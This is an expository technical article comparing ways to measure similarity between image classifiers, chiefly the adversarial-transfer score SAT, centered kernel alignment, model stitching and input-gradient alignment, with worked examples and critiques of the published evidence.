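# Adversarial transfer rate as a measure of similarity between neural networks, compared with representational similarity indices

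## Two ways to compare neural networks: by behaviour and by internal representation

An image classifier is a neural network that passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the predictions mostly match the labels on a set of example images. Two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, even when everything else is the same, and the weights of networks with different layer designs cannot be matched one to one. To find out whether two such networks have learnt the same thing, researchers instead compare their outputs (behavioural similarity) or their activations, the intermediate values that the layers produce (representational similarity).

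One reason to measure similarity in either way is to test the universality hypothesis, the claim that all networks trained for a given task are highly similar. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, note that the hypothesis would simplify interpretability research, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, because an insight into one network would apply more easily to others. They think the strict version is unlikely. A weaker version still matters to anyone who has found a flaw in one network and wants to know which others share it. People who build ensembles, groups of networks that vote on each answer, instead look for networks that differ, because a member that makes the same mistakes as the rest adds little.

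### Agreement on ordinary inputs

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs for which two networks predict the same class. Computing it requires neither labels nor access to either network's internals.

The weakness of the agreement rate is that the networks' accuracy limits how far it can vary. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, the disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two networks' error rates and at most their sum. Two networks that each get 5% of images wrong must therefore agree on at least 90%, however differently they work, because both are right on most images. High agreement on a test set may only mean that the test set is easy, and the survey notes that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out larger differences. Adversarial examples, which are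 inputs altered to cause errors, are a natural place to look for such differences.

### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class. The changes they found were hard to see. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint overlay of noise-like values was added.

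Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the most damaging change of that size. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it means something only together with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Under the ℓ∞ norm no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the ℓ₂ norm the limit applies to the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes, so that a large change in one place uses up what is available elsewhere. The attacker then looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

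maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a measure of the network's error that training reduces.

The usual tool for this is the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method uses it once, moving every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

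xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Starting from xₜ, the current version of the image, the attacker computes the input gradient there, keeps only its signs, and moves each pixel by a small step α. If the result lies outside the budget, the operation Π brings it back to the nearest allowed image, which under the ℓ∞ norm means cutting any pixel change larger than ε down to ε. Then the next step begins. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and run the procedure several times. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure is descent on the negative of the loss.)

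Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which is why the researchers regard PGD as about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. But the end points were far apart, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A network therefore has many different adversarial examples near the same image that are about equally effective against it but may not be equally effective against another network. The measured transfer rate between two networks thus depends on the attack procedure as well as the networks, and could change with a different choice of steps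 or starting points.

### The transfer rate

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on one network, the source, that also fool a second network, the target. Security researchers first took an interest in it because an attacker who cannot see inside a target can make adversarial examples on a substitute, in the hope that they also fool the target. The argument for using it as a similarity measure is that if the same small changes cause both networks to make errors, the two must respond to those changes in similar ways.

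Szegedy and colleagues reported an early table of such rates for six small networks trained on MNIST. Three of the six were linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the two with the lighter penalties, examples made on the more strongly penalised classifier produced an error rate of 87.1% on the other, but examples made on the less penalised one produced an error rate of only 11.7%. The rate in one direction can thus be a poor guide to the rate in the other, and a similarity score for the pair has to combine the two.

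Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The attack altered images as much as was needed to fool the source network completely. This took an average distortion of 0.1 for the more strongly penalised network and 0.062 for the other, so the examples made from the first carried larger changes. The low figure, an error rate of 11.7% on the altered images, is also hardly evidence of transfer, because the more strongly penalised network already misclassified 10% of the unaltered training images. Later measures avoid both problems by fixing ε in advance and counting only images that both networks classify correctly before the attack. SAT (Similarity by Attack Transferability), for instance, averages the rates from the two directions over such images and takes the logarithm.

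### Representations as matrices, and CKA

To compare the internal representations of two networks, a researcher feeds the same N inputs to both and records the activations of one layer in each. Each layer's activations form a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature, or neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation of those inputs.

The two matrices cannot be compared directly column by column, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and the two layers may have different numbers of neurons. But each row corresponds to the same image in both matrices. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) built their index on this correspondence in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They first measure how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compare the two sets of pairwise similarities. If both networks place two photographs of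 dogs close together and a truck far from either, the patterns of similarity match, even if the individual neurons respond differently.

The index is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its linear form, for representations X and Y from which the researcher has subtracted each column's mean, it is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every feature of X and every feature of Y. This sum equals the dot product between the two tables of pairwise input similarities, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each table written out as one long vector. The index can therefore compare input similarities through a calculation on features. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two tables are the same up to an overall factor.

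Rotating or reflecting the whole cloud of points does not change CKA, because it preserves the dot products between the inputs' representations. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number also has no effect, because the denominator cancels the factor, and neither does adding a constant to a feature, because centring removes it. An invertible linear map that stretches some directions more than others generally does change the score.

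Suppose two features represent four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Multiplying the second feature by ten lowers the representation's CKA with the original from 1 to about 0.71. Dividing the matching weights in the next layer by ten would keep the network's outputs exactly the same.

Two networks can compute the same function even when their internal representations differ by an invertible linear map. This is the argument for an index that ignores all such maps, as canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, does. Kornblith and colleagues argued against such an index on two grounds. First, when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are input examples, an invertible map can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so the index gives them all the same score and is useless. Second, training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks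 trained from different random weights agree on which directions are large. On this view, scale is part of what a network has learnt. The argument is persuasive for their purpose, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) can still score two networks as different when they compute the same function.

Linear CKA weights each direction in a representation by the variance along it, so high-variance directions dominate the score. Two representations can therefore differ a good deal in their low-variance directions and still score close to 1.

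Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each similarity index to find the most similar layer of another copy, which should be the layer in the same position. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time. The best index outside the CKA family, based on linear regression, found it 45.4% of the time, and none of the CCA variants exceeded 15.1%. With Transformers, a different network design, all the indexes did reasonably well and CKA's advantage largely disappeared. Matching layers between copies of one design is a narrower task than ranking pairs of different networks, and it does not directly test similarity in behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues add in their survey that changing the representation of a single input can shift CKA considerably.

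### Stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use what another has computed. The experimenter cuts both networks at some layer and joins the early layers of the first to the late layers of the second with a small trainable map, often a linear one. They then freeze the original weights and train only the map, on either the correct labels or the second network's outputs. The measure is the accuracy of the joined network minus that of the second network alone. A small drop in accuracy means that the first network's representation contains the information the late layers need, in a form that a simple map can convert.

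The stretched representation from the calculation above would not reduce a stitched network's performance, because a linear map can undo the stretch exactly. CKA and stitching therefore use different criteria for when two representations count as the same, even though both use the network's internal representations.

### Where the measures fall

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers more than 50 measures and divides them into representational ones, which compare activations, and functional ones, which compare outputs. "Functional" is the survey's term for behavioural. Transfer rates are functional, in a group of measures that use gradients or adversarial examples, while CKA is representational. Stitching requires access to the layers of both networks, but the survey counts it as functional because its score is computed from the outputs of the joined network.

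| Measure | What it compares | What it requires | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Predicted classes on ordinary inputs | Outputs of both networks | Functional, from predicted classes |
| Transfer rate | Errors of the target on examples made to fool the source | Correct labels and, for PGD, the source's input gradients | Functional, from adversarial examples |
| Model stitching | Accuracy of the joined network and of the original | Layers of both networks, correct labels for scoring, some training | Functional, from stitching |
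| Linear CKA | Pairwise relations among inputs in two layers | Activations of both networks | Representational, from similarity matrices |

If two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes entirely from the final classification layer. But networks can produce the same outputs through quite different activations. The survey concludes that one cannot generally expect functional and representational measures to correlate.

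That conclusion is about what is possible, and it leaves open what trained networks are usually like. Comparing raw scores can't answer this, because a CKA of 0.8 and a transfer rate of 40% have no common scale, and the transfer rate changes with ε. But we can compare how the measures rank pairs of networks, by checking whether the pairs with the highest transfer rates also have the highest CKA and lose the least accuracy when stitched.

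## A similarity score built from transferred attacks, tested on 69 image classifiers

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, proposed the score SAT and used it to compare 69 image classifiers. They wanted a measure that works for any pair of networks, whatever their designs, and still distinguishes networks whose predictions on ordinary images are nearly the same. The paper was published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.

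### The formula

For two networks A and B the score is:

SAT(A, B) = log max{ εₛ , 100 × (1 / 2|X|) × Σ [ 𝟙(A(x_B) ≠ y) + 𝟙(B(x_A) ≠ y) ] }

X is the set of images that both networks classify correctly before any attack, and |X| is the number of them. For an image x with correct label y, x_A is the version altered to fool A and x_B is the version altered to fool B. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in its brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum over X counts the errors each network makes on images altered to fool the other. Dividing by 2|X| averages the two directions, and multiplying by 100 gives a percentage. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a small constant εₛ replaces the percentage when no attack transfers. This constant is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε.

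Suppose networks A and B both classify 4,000 images correctly. Adversarial examples made on A fool B for 800 of them (20%), and those made on B fool A for 1,600 (40%). The average is 30%, so the similarity score is the natural logarithm of 30, or 3.40. A network compared with itself scores log 100, about 4.6, provided the attack always works. Because the score is logarithmic, doubling the average transfer rate adds about 0.69, whether from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

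Raising e to the power of the score converts it back into a percentage. This is exact for one pair of networks, but most of the published figures are averages over many pairs. Converting an average of logarithms gives the geometric mean of the rates, which is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the rates vary. For example, two pairs with rates of 5% and 45% have an ordinary mean of 25% but a geometric mean of 15%. The converted percentages below are therefore typical rates, somewhat lower than the ordinary averages.

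### The survey of architectures

The 69 networks, which form 2,346 pairs, came from a public library of image classifiers. All were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and their accuracy on it was between 79% and 83%. Hwang and colleagues left out networks trained in unusual ways, such as with extra data, and those with very small or large input images. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, which under the usual ℓ∞ norm lets each pixel value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. To save computation, they used 5,000 images, a tenth of ImageNet's validation set.

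To find out which design choices affect the score, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 features and fitted a regression that predicts a pair's SAT from the features on which the two networks differ. They then shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The base architecture had the largest effect. This feature records whether a network is, for example, convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) or a Transformer (it cuts the image into patches and combines information across them). The stem, which is the first layer to process the pixels, came next, followed by the input resolution and the type of normalisation layer. Depth-wise and group convolutions, two variants that need less computation than ordinary convolution, had little effect.

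The ranking below first place is hard to interpret because design features tend to occur together. Every network that the researchers list as a Transformer uses layer normalisation and the GELU activation function, so the regression has little information for separating the effects of these three features. Input resolution is also hard to interpret, because the researchers resize the attacked image when the target network takes a different size, and resizing can smooth away fine pixel changes. Some of the apparent dissimilarity between networks with different input resolutions may come from this resizing.

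The researchers also sorted the networks into ten clusters, a number they fixed in advance, so that scores would tend to be higher within clusters than between them. Most clusters match recognisable families. One holds ResNet-50 and its relatives, and another holds mainly designs found by automated search. But ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, shares a cluster with Swin-T, a Transformer. Both use layer normalisation, GELU and a stem that cuts the image into 4×4 patches. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which have no attention mechanism, join the plain Transformers that share their 16×16 patch stem. A version of the Transformer ViT-B with 32×32 patches is grouped with convolutional networks. The researchers describe only a weak block pattern in the raw scores, so the clusters are not sharply separate.

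### Retraining one architecture

Hwang and colleagues then measured SAT between networks of the same design, using either ResNet-50, a convolutional network, or ViT-S, a small Transformer. They trained 21 copies of ResNet-50 and 16 of ViT-S from different random weights. In other sets, the networks differed in their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or in the whole training regime, including how images were distorted during training and the kind of supervision.

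| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50: average SAT | Typical rate | ViT-S: average SAT | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
| Hyperparameters | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |

The average score across all pairs of the 69 architectures is 2.73, or about 15%. The researchers conclude that designing a new architecture yields more diversity than retraining an old one.

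For ResNet-50, changing only the training regime divides the typical transfer rate by about 2.6, and moving to the mixed set of 69 architectures divides it by a further 1.7. For ViT-S, the two factors are nearly equal, at 2.2 and 2.0. The 69 networks also differ in starting weights, hyperparameters and, to some extent, training regime, as the researchers acknowledge, so their typical rate of 15% is not the effect of architecture alone. However, the sets used to compare regimes include some unusual procedures that the 69-network survey excluded, such as two ResNet-50 networks trained using a billion-scale collection of unlabelled images. Including these procedures widens the differences between regimes and makes the further drop look smaller. Separating the effects of architecture and regime would require training many architectures with the same recipe.

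The result for random starting weights is clearer, because nothing else was changed. Two copies of ResNet-50 trained from different starting weights are fooled by each other's adversarial examples about 69% of the time.

### Does the choice of attack matter?

PGD can find many different adversarial examples near one image, so another attack might rank the pairs differently. Hwang and colleagues recomputed the scores for eight of the networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and found a correlation of 0.98 with the PGD scores. Patch-Fool, an attack designed for Transformers, gave a correlation of 0.91 with ViT-S as the source and the other 68 networks as targets. They report similar results for attacks designed to transfer well and for one restricted to coarse patterns. The ranking of pairs therefore seems to depend little on the attack. The transfer rates themselves could still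 be consistently higher or lower under another attack, and these checks did not vary ε.

The direction of transfer matters more. Adding one new network to the survey would normally require adversarial examples from all 70 networks. To shorten this, the researchers made examples only on the new network and tested them on the existing ones. These one-sided scores correlate with the full scores at 0.82, so they account for about two thirds of the variance in the full scores.

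The score is harder to interpret for adversarially trained networks. Five ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 with a different method of adversarial training, have an average SAT of 3.15, or about 23%. The researchers compare this with the 3.27 for ResNet-50 under different regimes and infer that methods of adversarial training differ about as much as ordinary training regimes do. But the two figures come from different datasets, and the maximum score is lower for adversarially trained networks. The formula counts every altered image, including those that failed to fool the network they were made to attack. An adversarially trained network resists many direct attacks, so even two identical copies would score well below the usual maximum of 4.6. A rate of 23% may therefore mean that the networks are different, or only that they are hard to fool.

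A milder form of the same problem affects ordinary networks. Some targets are easier to fool than others, whichever network the attack was made on, and the formula does not correct for this. Two fragile networks can get a high score partly because any well-made perturbation fools each of them.

### What SAT is meant to approximate

Hwang and colleagues justify the score using decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which a network's predicted class changes. If two networks have the same boundaries, they give the same answer to every input, so the gap between their boundaries would be a natural measure of difference. Nobody can compute that gap over the whole space of images, but an ideal attack could test for it one image at a time by moving each image just past the source network's boundary. The altered image would fool the target network only if the target's boundary lay close by, so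 the share of images that failed to fool it would show how often the two boundaries are far apart.

Unlike that ideal attack, PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget allows, and often ends well beyond the source's boundary. The example can then transfer even if the target's boundary lies some way further out than the source's. Measurements in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) show how large this overshoot can be.

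Tramèr and colleagues measured boundaries directly. From a given input they chose a direction and moved along it in steps of 0.05 until the network changed its answer. The distance covered is the minimum distance for that network and direction. They then did the same with a second network along the same direction, and the difference between the two distances is the inter-boundary distance:

inter-boundary distance = | minimum distance for network 1 − minimum distance for network 2 |

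They used directions towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test input of another class, and towards a random input of another class. They trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network on MNIST's handwritten digits and on DREBIN, a malware dataset. For most pairs of classifiers, and in all three kinds of direction, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the input was to either.

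In one comparison of two neural networks on MNIST, the source network's boundary lay at an average ℓ₂ distance of 1.64 in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. Even then, a perturbation of about 2.3 would have been enough on average to cross both boundaries, and the attack used perturbations of size 5. A high transfer rate at that size shows that the two boundaries lie within a few units of each other in the attacked direction, but it is not enough to distinguish a gap of 0.32 from one of 0.63. Smaller perturbations would make the test more sensitive to such differences.

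Hwang and colleagues say this method measures the distance to one network's boundary "without considering the other model". That is true of the minimum distance, but the inter-boundary distance compares both networks along one line. Their practical objection is stronger. When they tried the method on ImageNet networks, it often failed to converge and gave very small differences, so they could not use it on all 69.

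Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear classifier and a quadratic one (which can also use products of pixel values) to tell threes from sevens. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in threes and equal signs in sevens. The product of these pixels reveals the class, but only the quadratic classifier can use it. After training on the altered images, small changes could still fool either classifier, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. This lack of transfer reflected the classifiers' reliance on different features of the same data. The dataset is artificial, and they leave open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

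### Agreement between the images

The other boundary measure doesn't use an attack. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, take three random images and consider the plane through them in the space of possible inputs. Every point on the plane is a blend of the three images. They evaluate two networks at 2,500 points on the plane and record the share of points to which both give the same class. The reproducibility score is the average of this share over 500 such triplets. They stay near real images because the class regions far away from them turn out to be smooth and uninformative.

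On CIFAR-10, the score between separately trained copies of one design was 83.7% for ResNet-18, 75.1% for a small Transformer and 66.5% for MLP-Mixer, all with the same standard optimiser. Convolutional designs had similar class regions to one another, while the Transformer, MLP-Mixer and a fully connected network differed from them and from one another. Somepalli and colleagues found the same broad pattern as the SAT survey, on a different dataset and without adversarial examples. Accuracy may explain part of this pattern, since ResNet-18 classified 95% of test images correctly and the other two far fewer, but it can't explain all of it, because the Transformer was less accurate than MLP-Mixer (75% against 82%) yet scored higher.

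Hwang and colleagues argue that SAT takes less computation and is more stable than the reproducibility score. They count about 510,000 evaluations to compare a pair of networks using SAT with 5,000 images and 50 attack steps, and 2.5 million using the reproducibility score with 500 triplets. To test stability, they compared ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T on ten different samples at several sample sizes. With about equal computation, the standard deviation was 0.77 percentage points for SAT's rate with 5,000 images and 1.54 for the reproducibility score with 100 triplets.

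This favours SAT less than it seems to, because the two percentages measure different things and a standard deviation is only small or large relative to how much a measure's scores differ between pairs of networks. If reproducibility scores differed twice as much between pairs as SAT scores do, the two methods would be equally precise. The researchers also object that ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow more than 160 million combinations of three, too many for any sample to cover. But a random sample of triplets can estimate the average without covering every combination.

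### Ensembles as a test of validity

A similarity score needs some outside evidence that it measures similarity. Hwang and colleagues accept that no ground truth exists for how alike two architectures are, and they use ensembles as an indirect test. They measured the gain from averaging the members' outputs as the share of the members' average error that the ensemble eliminates:

error reduction rate = 1 − (error of the ensemble) / (average error of its members)

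Over all 2,346 pairs, SAT has a correlation of −0.32 with ensemble gain. A negative correlation is expected because more similar networks gain less from being combined. The researchers call the correlation strong, but its square is 0.10, so SAT accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in ensemble gain. The reported p-value, close to zero, is evidence that some correlation exists, not that it is strong. Even that evidence is overstated if the calculation treats the pairs as independent, because each network appears in 68 of them.

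In a more practical test, the researchers built ensembles of two to five networks, choosing the members from one of the clusters, from several, or at random.

| Size of ensemble | All from one SAT cluster | Each from a different SAT cluster | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.13% | 7.84% | 7.78% |
| 3 | 10.17% | 11.20% | 11.11% |
| 4 | 11.70% | 13.00% | 12.90% |
| 5 | 12.58% | 14.11% | 14.01% |

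The figures are error reduction rates. Choosing all members from one cluster lowers the rate by up to about 1.4 percentage points compared with a random choice. Choosing from different clusters raises it by at most 0.1 points, probably because a random selection from ten clusters is already spread over several of them. Individual networks misclassify about 20% of images, so that gain is around 0.02 points of accuracy. SAT can help avoid combining near-duplicates, but in this experiment it was of little use for finding an especially good combination.

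The ensemble results also differ too little to show that SAT or any other measure captures similarity better than the rest. When the researchers clustered networks by reproducibility scores instead, five networks from five clusters reduced the error by 14.05%, compared with 14.11% with SAT. Oddly, when they clustered networks by the list of 13 design features, five networks from a single cluster reduced it by 14.37%, more than any SAT-based choice of five.

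A separate comparison on eight networks includes the boundary distances of Tramèr and colleagues. Hwang and colleagues report that only SAT correlates strongly with the performance of two-network ensembles. They call this correlation positive, though it is negative over the full set. The two statements are compatible only if "performance" here means the ensemble's error. The comparison is weak evidence in any case, because eight networks make only 28 pairs.

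### Choosing a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a small network, the student, learns from the predictions of an already trained teacher. Earlier studies disagreed on whether a similar or a dissimilar teacher is better. Hwang and colleagues trained 25 small Transformers, each with a different teacher, and compared each student's results with its similarity to its teacher. They computed SAT between the teacher and a larger relative of the student, because the student itself was too inaccurate.

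Across all 25 teachers, the correlation was −0.32, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.70 among Transformer teachers, meaning more similar teachers were better, and −0.51 among the rest. The researchers suggest that a similar teacher gives guidance that is easy to follow, while a very different one keeps the student from overfitting. That would reconcile the earlier studies, but the evidence is weak. The reported p-value of 0.078 for the Transformer group implies only about seven teachers, and adding one more could change the correlation a great deal. The best single student had a convolutional teacher.

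### What the survey leaves open

All of these tests compare SAT with other aspects of the networks' behaviour. An ensemble gains when its members make different errors, and a student learns from its teacher's outputs. Hwang and colleagues mention the paper by Kornblith and colleagues that introduced CKA, but they do not compute CKA for any pair of their networks, so the survey provides no evidence on whether networks with a high SAT also have similar representations. They set aside earlier methods, including comparisons of layers, on the grounds that these either give no numerical score or cannot handle different architectures. CKA does both, although someone still has to choose which layers to compare when the architectures differ.

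The narrow range of accuracy keeps large differences in skill from being mistaken for other kinds of difference, but it also means that the scores have an established use only among networks of similar accuracy. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers compared a fully trained network with versions saved during training. The score was already 4.46 after 20 of 180 epochs, or passes through the training data. The version from epoch 0, at the start of training, scored 2.84 (about 17%), slightly above the average of 2.73 between the fully trained ImageNet networks. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ. But a network that has learnt next to nothing makes many errors on altered images for reasons unrelated to the attack, and SAT counts those errors as similarity.

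All 69 networks were also trained on the same photographs. This removes one source of variation from the comparison of architectures, but it makes the typical rate of 15% between different designs hard to explain. The designs might lead to partly similar solutions on any data, or the networks might share weaknesses because they learnt the same patterns from the shared images. Distinguishing between these explanations would require networks trained on separate data, which the survey doesn't include.

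## Input gradients: why attacks transfer, and a similarity measure in their own right

A transfer rate counts errors without showing why they occur, but a short calculation with input gradients explains much of what determines the rate. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) present the calculation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (USENIX Security 2019). They assume that the perturbation is small enough for each network's loss to change linearly with the input.

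### The first-order result

Let gₛ be the source's input gradient at some image and gₜ the target's input gradient at the same image. At constant slope, a perturbation δ changes the target's loss by the dot product of δ and gₜ. An attacker who cannot see gₜ instead picks the δ that raises the source's loss most. Under an ℓ₂ budget, this is a step of length ε along the source's gradient:

δ = ε · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

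The effect of this step on the target is:

rise in the target's loss = ε · (gₛ · gₜ) / ‖gₛ‖ = ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos(gₛ, gₜ)

The last factor is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attack directly on the target has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by ε‖gₜ‖, the most any step of that length can raise it. The length of the source's gradient cancels out because the attacker uses only its direction.

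Demontis and colleagues stop at the rise in loss. To get from there to a transfer rate we need a threshold, the margin m, which is the rise at which the target's prediction changes. The example transfers if:

ε · ‖gₜ‖ · cos(gₛ, gₜ) > m

In the two-class setting, the labels y are +1 and −1, and the loss is −y·f(x), where f(x) is the classifier's score. The classifier is wrong once the loss exceeds zero, so the margin m is y·f(x), the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. With more than two classes, the rise in loss needed to cause an error also depends on which wrong class's score increases.

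With ε = 0.5 and m = 1, if the target's gradient has length 4, the loss rises by twice the cosine, so the target gives a wrong answer once the cosine exceeds 0.5. If the target's gradient has length 1, the loss rises by at most 0.5, even when the source's gradient is parallel to it, so the attack never succeeds.

With the same numbers, SAT can rate a less similar pair as more similar. Suppose two networks both have gradients of length 4, with a cosine of 0.6 between them at every image. The rise is 1.2 whichever network the attack comes from, so every example transfers. Two other networks have gradients of length 1.5 that point in the same direction. The rise is 0.75, so no example transfers. SAT would give the first pair its maximum score and the second its minimum.

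Most published transfer rates come from ℓ∞ attacks, for which the best step is that of the fast gradient sign method. Transfer then depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with each pixel weighted by the size of the target's gradient there. If the signs agree on pixels that carry 60% of the total weight and disagree on the rest, the transferred attack raises the loss 20% as much as a direct attack would.

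### Testing the three factors

Demontis and colleagues propose three quantities that affect transfer. The formula gives the first two, the size of the target's input gradient and the cosine, which they call gradient alignment. The third is the variability of the loss landscape, meaning how much the source's loss at a given point changes when they retrain the source on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, an attack is likely to end at a peak that exists only in that source. Variability therefore measures how good the source is for making attacks, whatever the target.

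They tested these ideas on images of handwritten eights and nines, using six kinds of classifier: linear support vector machines, support vector machines with a curved boundary, logistic regression, ridge regression, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees). They trained two versions of each kind, one strongly regularised, meaning that training penalised complexity heavily, and the other regularised weakly or not at all. The sources and targets learnt from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the researchers repeated everything ten times.

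Within each kind of model that has usable gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and withstood direct attacks better. Attacks crafted on it also transferred better on average, even when it had only a fifth of the training data. A network can therefore have a high transfer rate to many targets because it is smooth, without being especially similar to any of them.

Gradient size did not predict vulnerability across different kinds of classifier. The weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Differences in margin probably explain this, because vulnerability depends on the ratio of gradient size to margin. Multiplying a classifier's score by ten makes both its gradients and its margins ten times larger without changing any prediction. Gradient size alone is therefore a fair guide only among classifiers whose scores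 have similar scales.

Across all the source-target pairs tested, gradient alignment, measured by cosine, had a statistically significant relationship with two other quantities. The first was the correlation between the perturbation made on the source and the one made on the target. The second was the target's error rate under the transferred attack divided by its error rate under a direct attack.

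The first check is less informative than it looks because six of the ten sources were linear classifiers. The best ℓ₂ perturbation of a linear classifier points along its gradient, apart from any clipping to valid pixel values, so the two quantities are nearly the same for pairs of linear classifiers. The second check is a better test, and dividing by the error under a direct attack removes much of the effect of the target's fragility. The raw transfer rate keeps that effect, so Demontis and colleagues warn that alignment is "only a relative measure" of transferability. Alignment can rank several sources against one target but cannot predict which of several targets will be easiest to fool.

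They repeated the tests on the DREBIN malware data, where an attack could only add features to a program, up to 30 of them, and the main findings held except for random forests. A forest's output changes in jumps, so its input gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the first-order formula predicts no transfer to it. Yet on the digit images, small perturbations made on most other classifiers fooled the forests easily. In one tree, a branch tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, where each attack changed few features, the forests were much more robust. Transfer to forests thus depended heavily on how many features the attack changed, which has little to do with how similar the two classifiers were.

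### Comparing the gradients directly

Since the cosine is the part of the formula that describes the pair, it can be measured directly instead of the transfer rate. It is the same in both directions, and computing it requires neither an attack nor a budget. It also depends only on the functions the two networks compute. Stretching a hidden layer and undoing the stretch in the next layer can change CKA but leaves the input gradient unchanged, which is one way CKA and transfer can disagree.

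The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists an index of this kind, proposed by Jones and colleagues, that compares saliency maps. A saliency map records how strongly each pixel affects the score of a class. For networks A and B, with class scores A_c and B_c, the index is:

similarity = average over images and classes of cos( |∇ₓA_c(x)| , |∇ₓB_c(x)| )

The bars remove the sign of each gradient entry, so the index measures whether two networks are sensitive to the same pixels and ignores whether brightening a pixel pushes them towards the same answer. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their saliency maps are identical and score 1. Taking absolute values also raises the baseline. Two unrelated gradients with normally distributed entries have an expected cosine of 0, but their saliency maps score about 0.64. Scores from this index therefore cannot be compared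 with ordinary gradient cosines, and they are a poor guide to transfer, which depends on the signs.

Ordinary cosines have the opposite problem of often being close to zero even for networks that behave alike. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, compared a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The two predicted the same class for 80.7% of images, but the average cosine between their input gradients was 0.043. This is small for two closely related designs, although it is larger than random directions would give. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the cosine between random directions in that many dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.0026.

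This is partly because a gradient describes the slope at a single point, and small ripples in a function can dominate its slope. Adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(200x) to a network's score changes the score by at most 0.01 but changes the slope by up to 2. A perturbation of 0.5 passes over about 16 ripples, so they hardly change the network's response to it. Two networks can therefore have nearly unrelated gradients at an image and still respond alike to a perturbation of realistic size.

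Slopes also change within the budget. The ResNet-50's input gradient had an average length of 0.056 at unaltered images and 0.453 at images attacked with PGD, about eight times as much. The assumption of constant slope clearly fails in this case, and the gradient at the starting image poorly represents the gradients along the attack's path.

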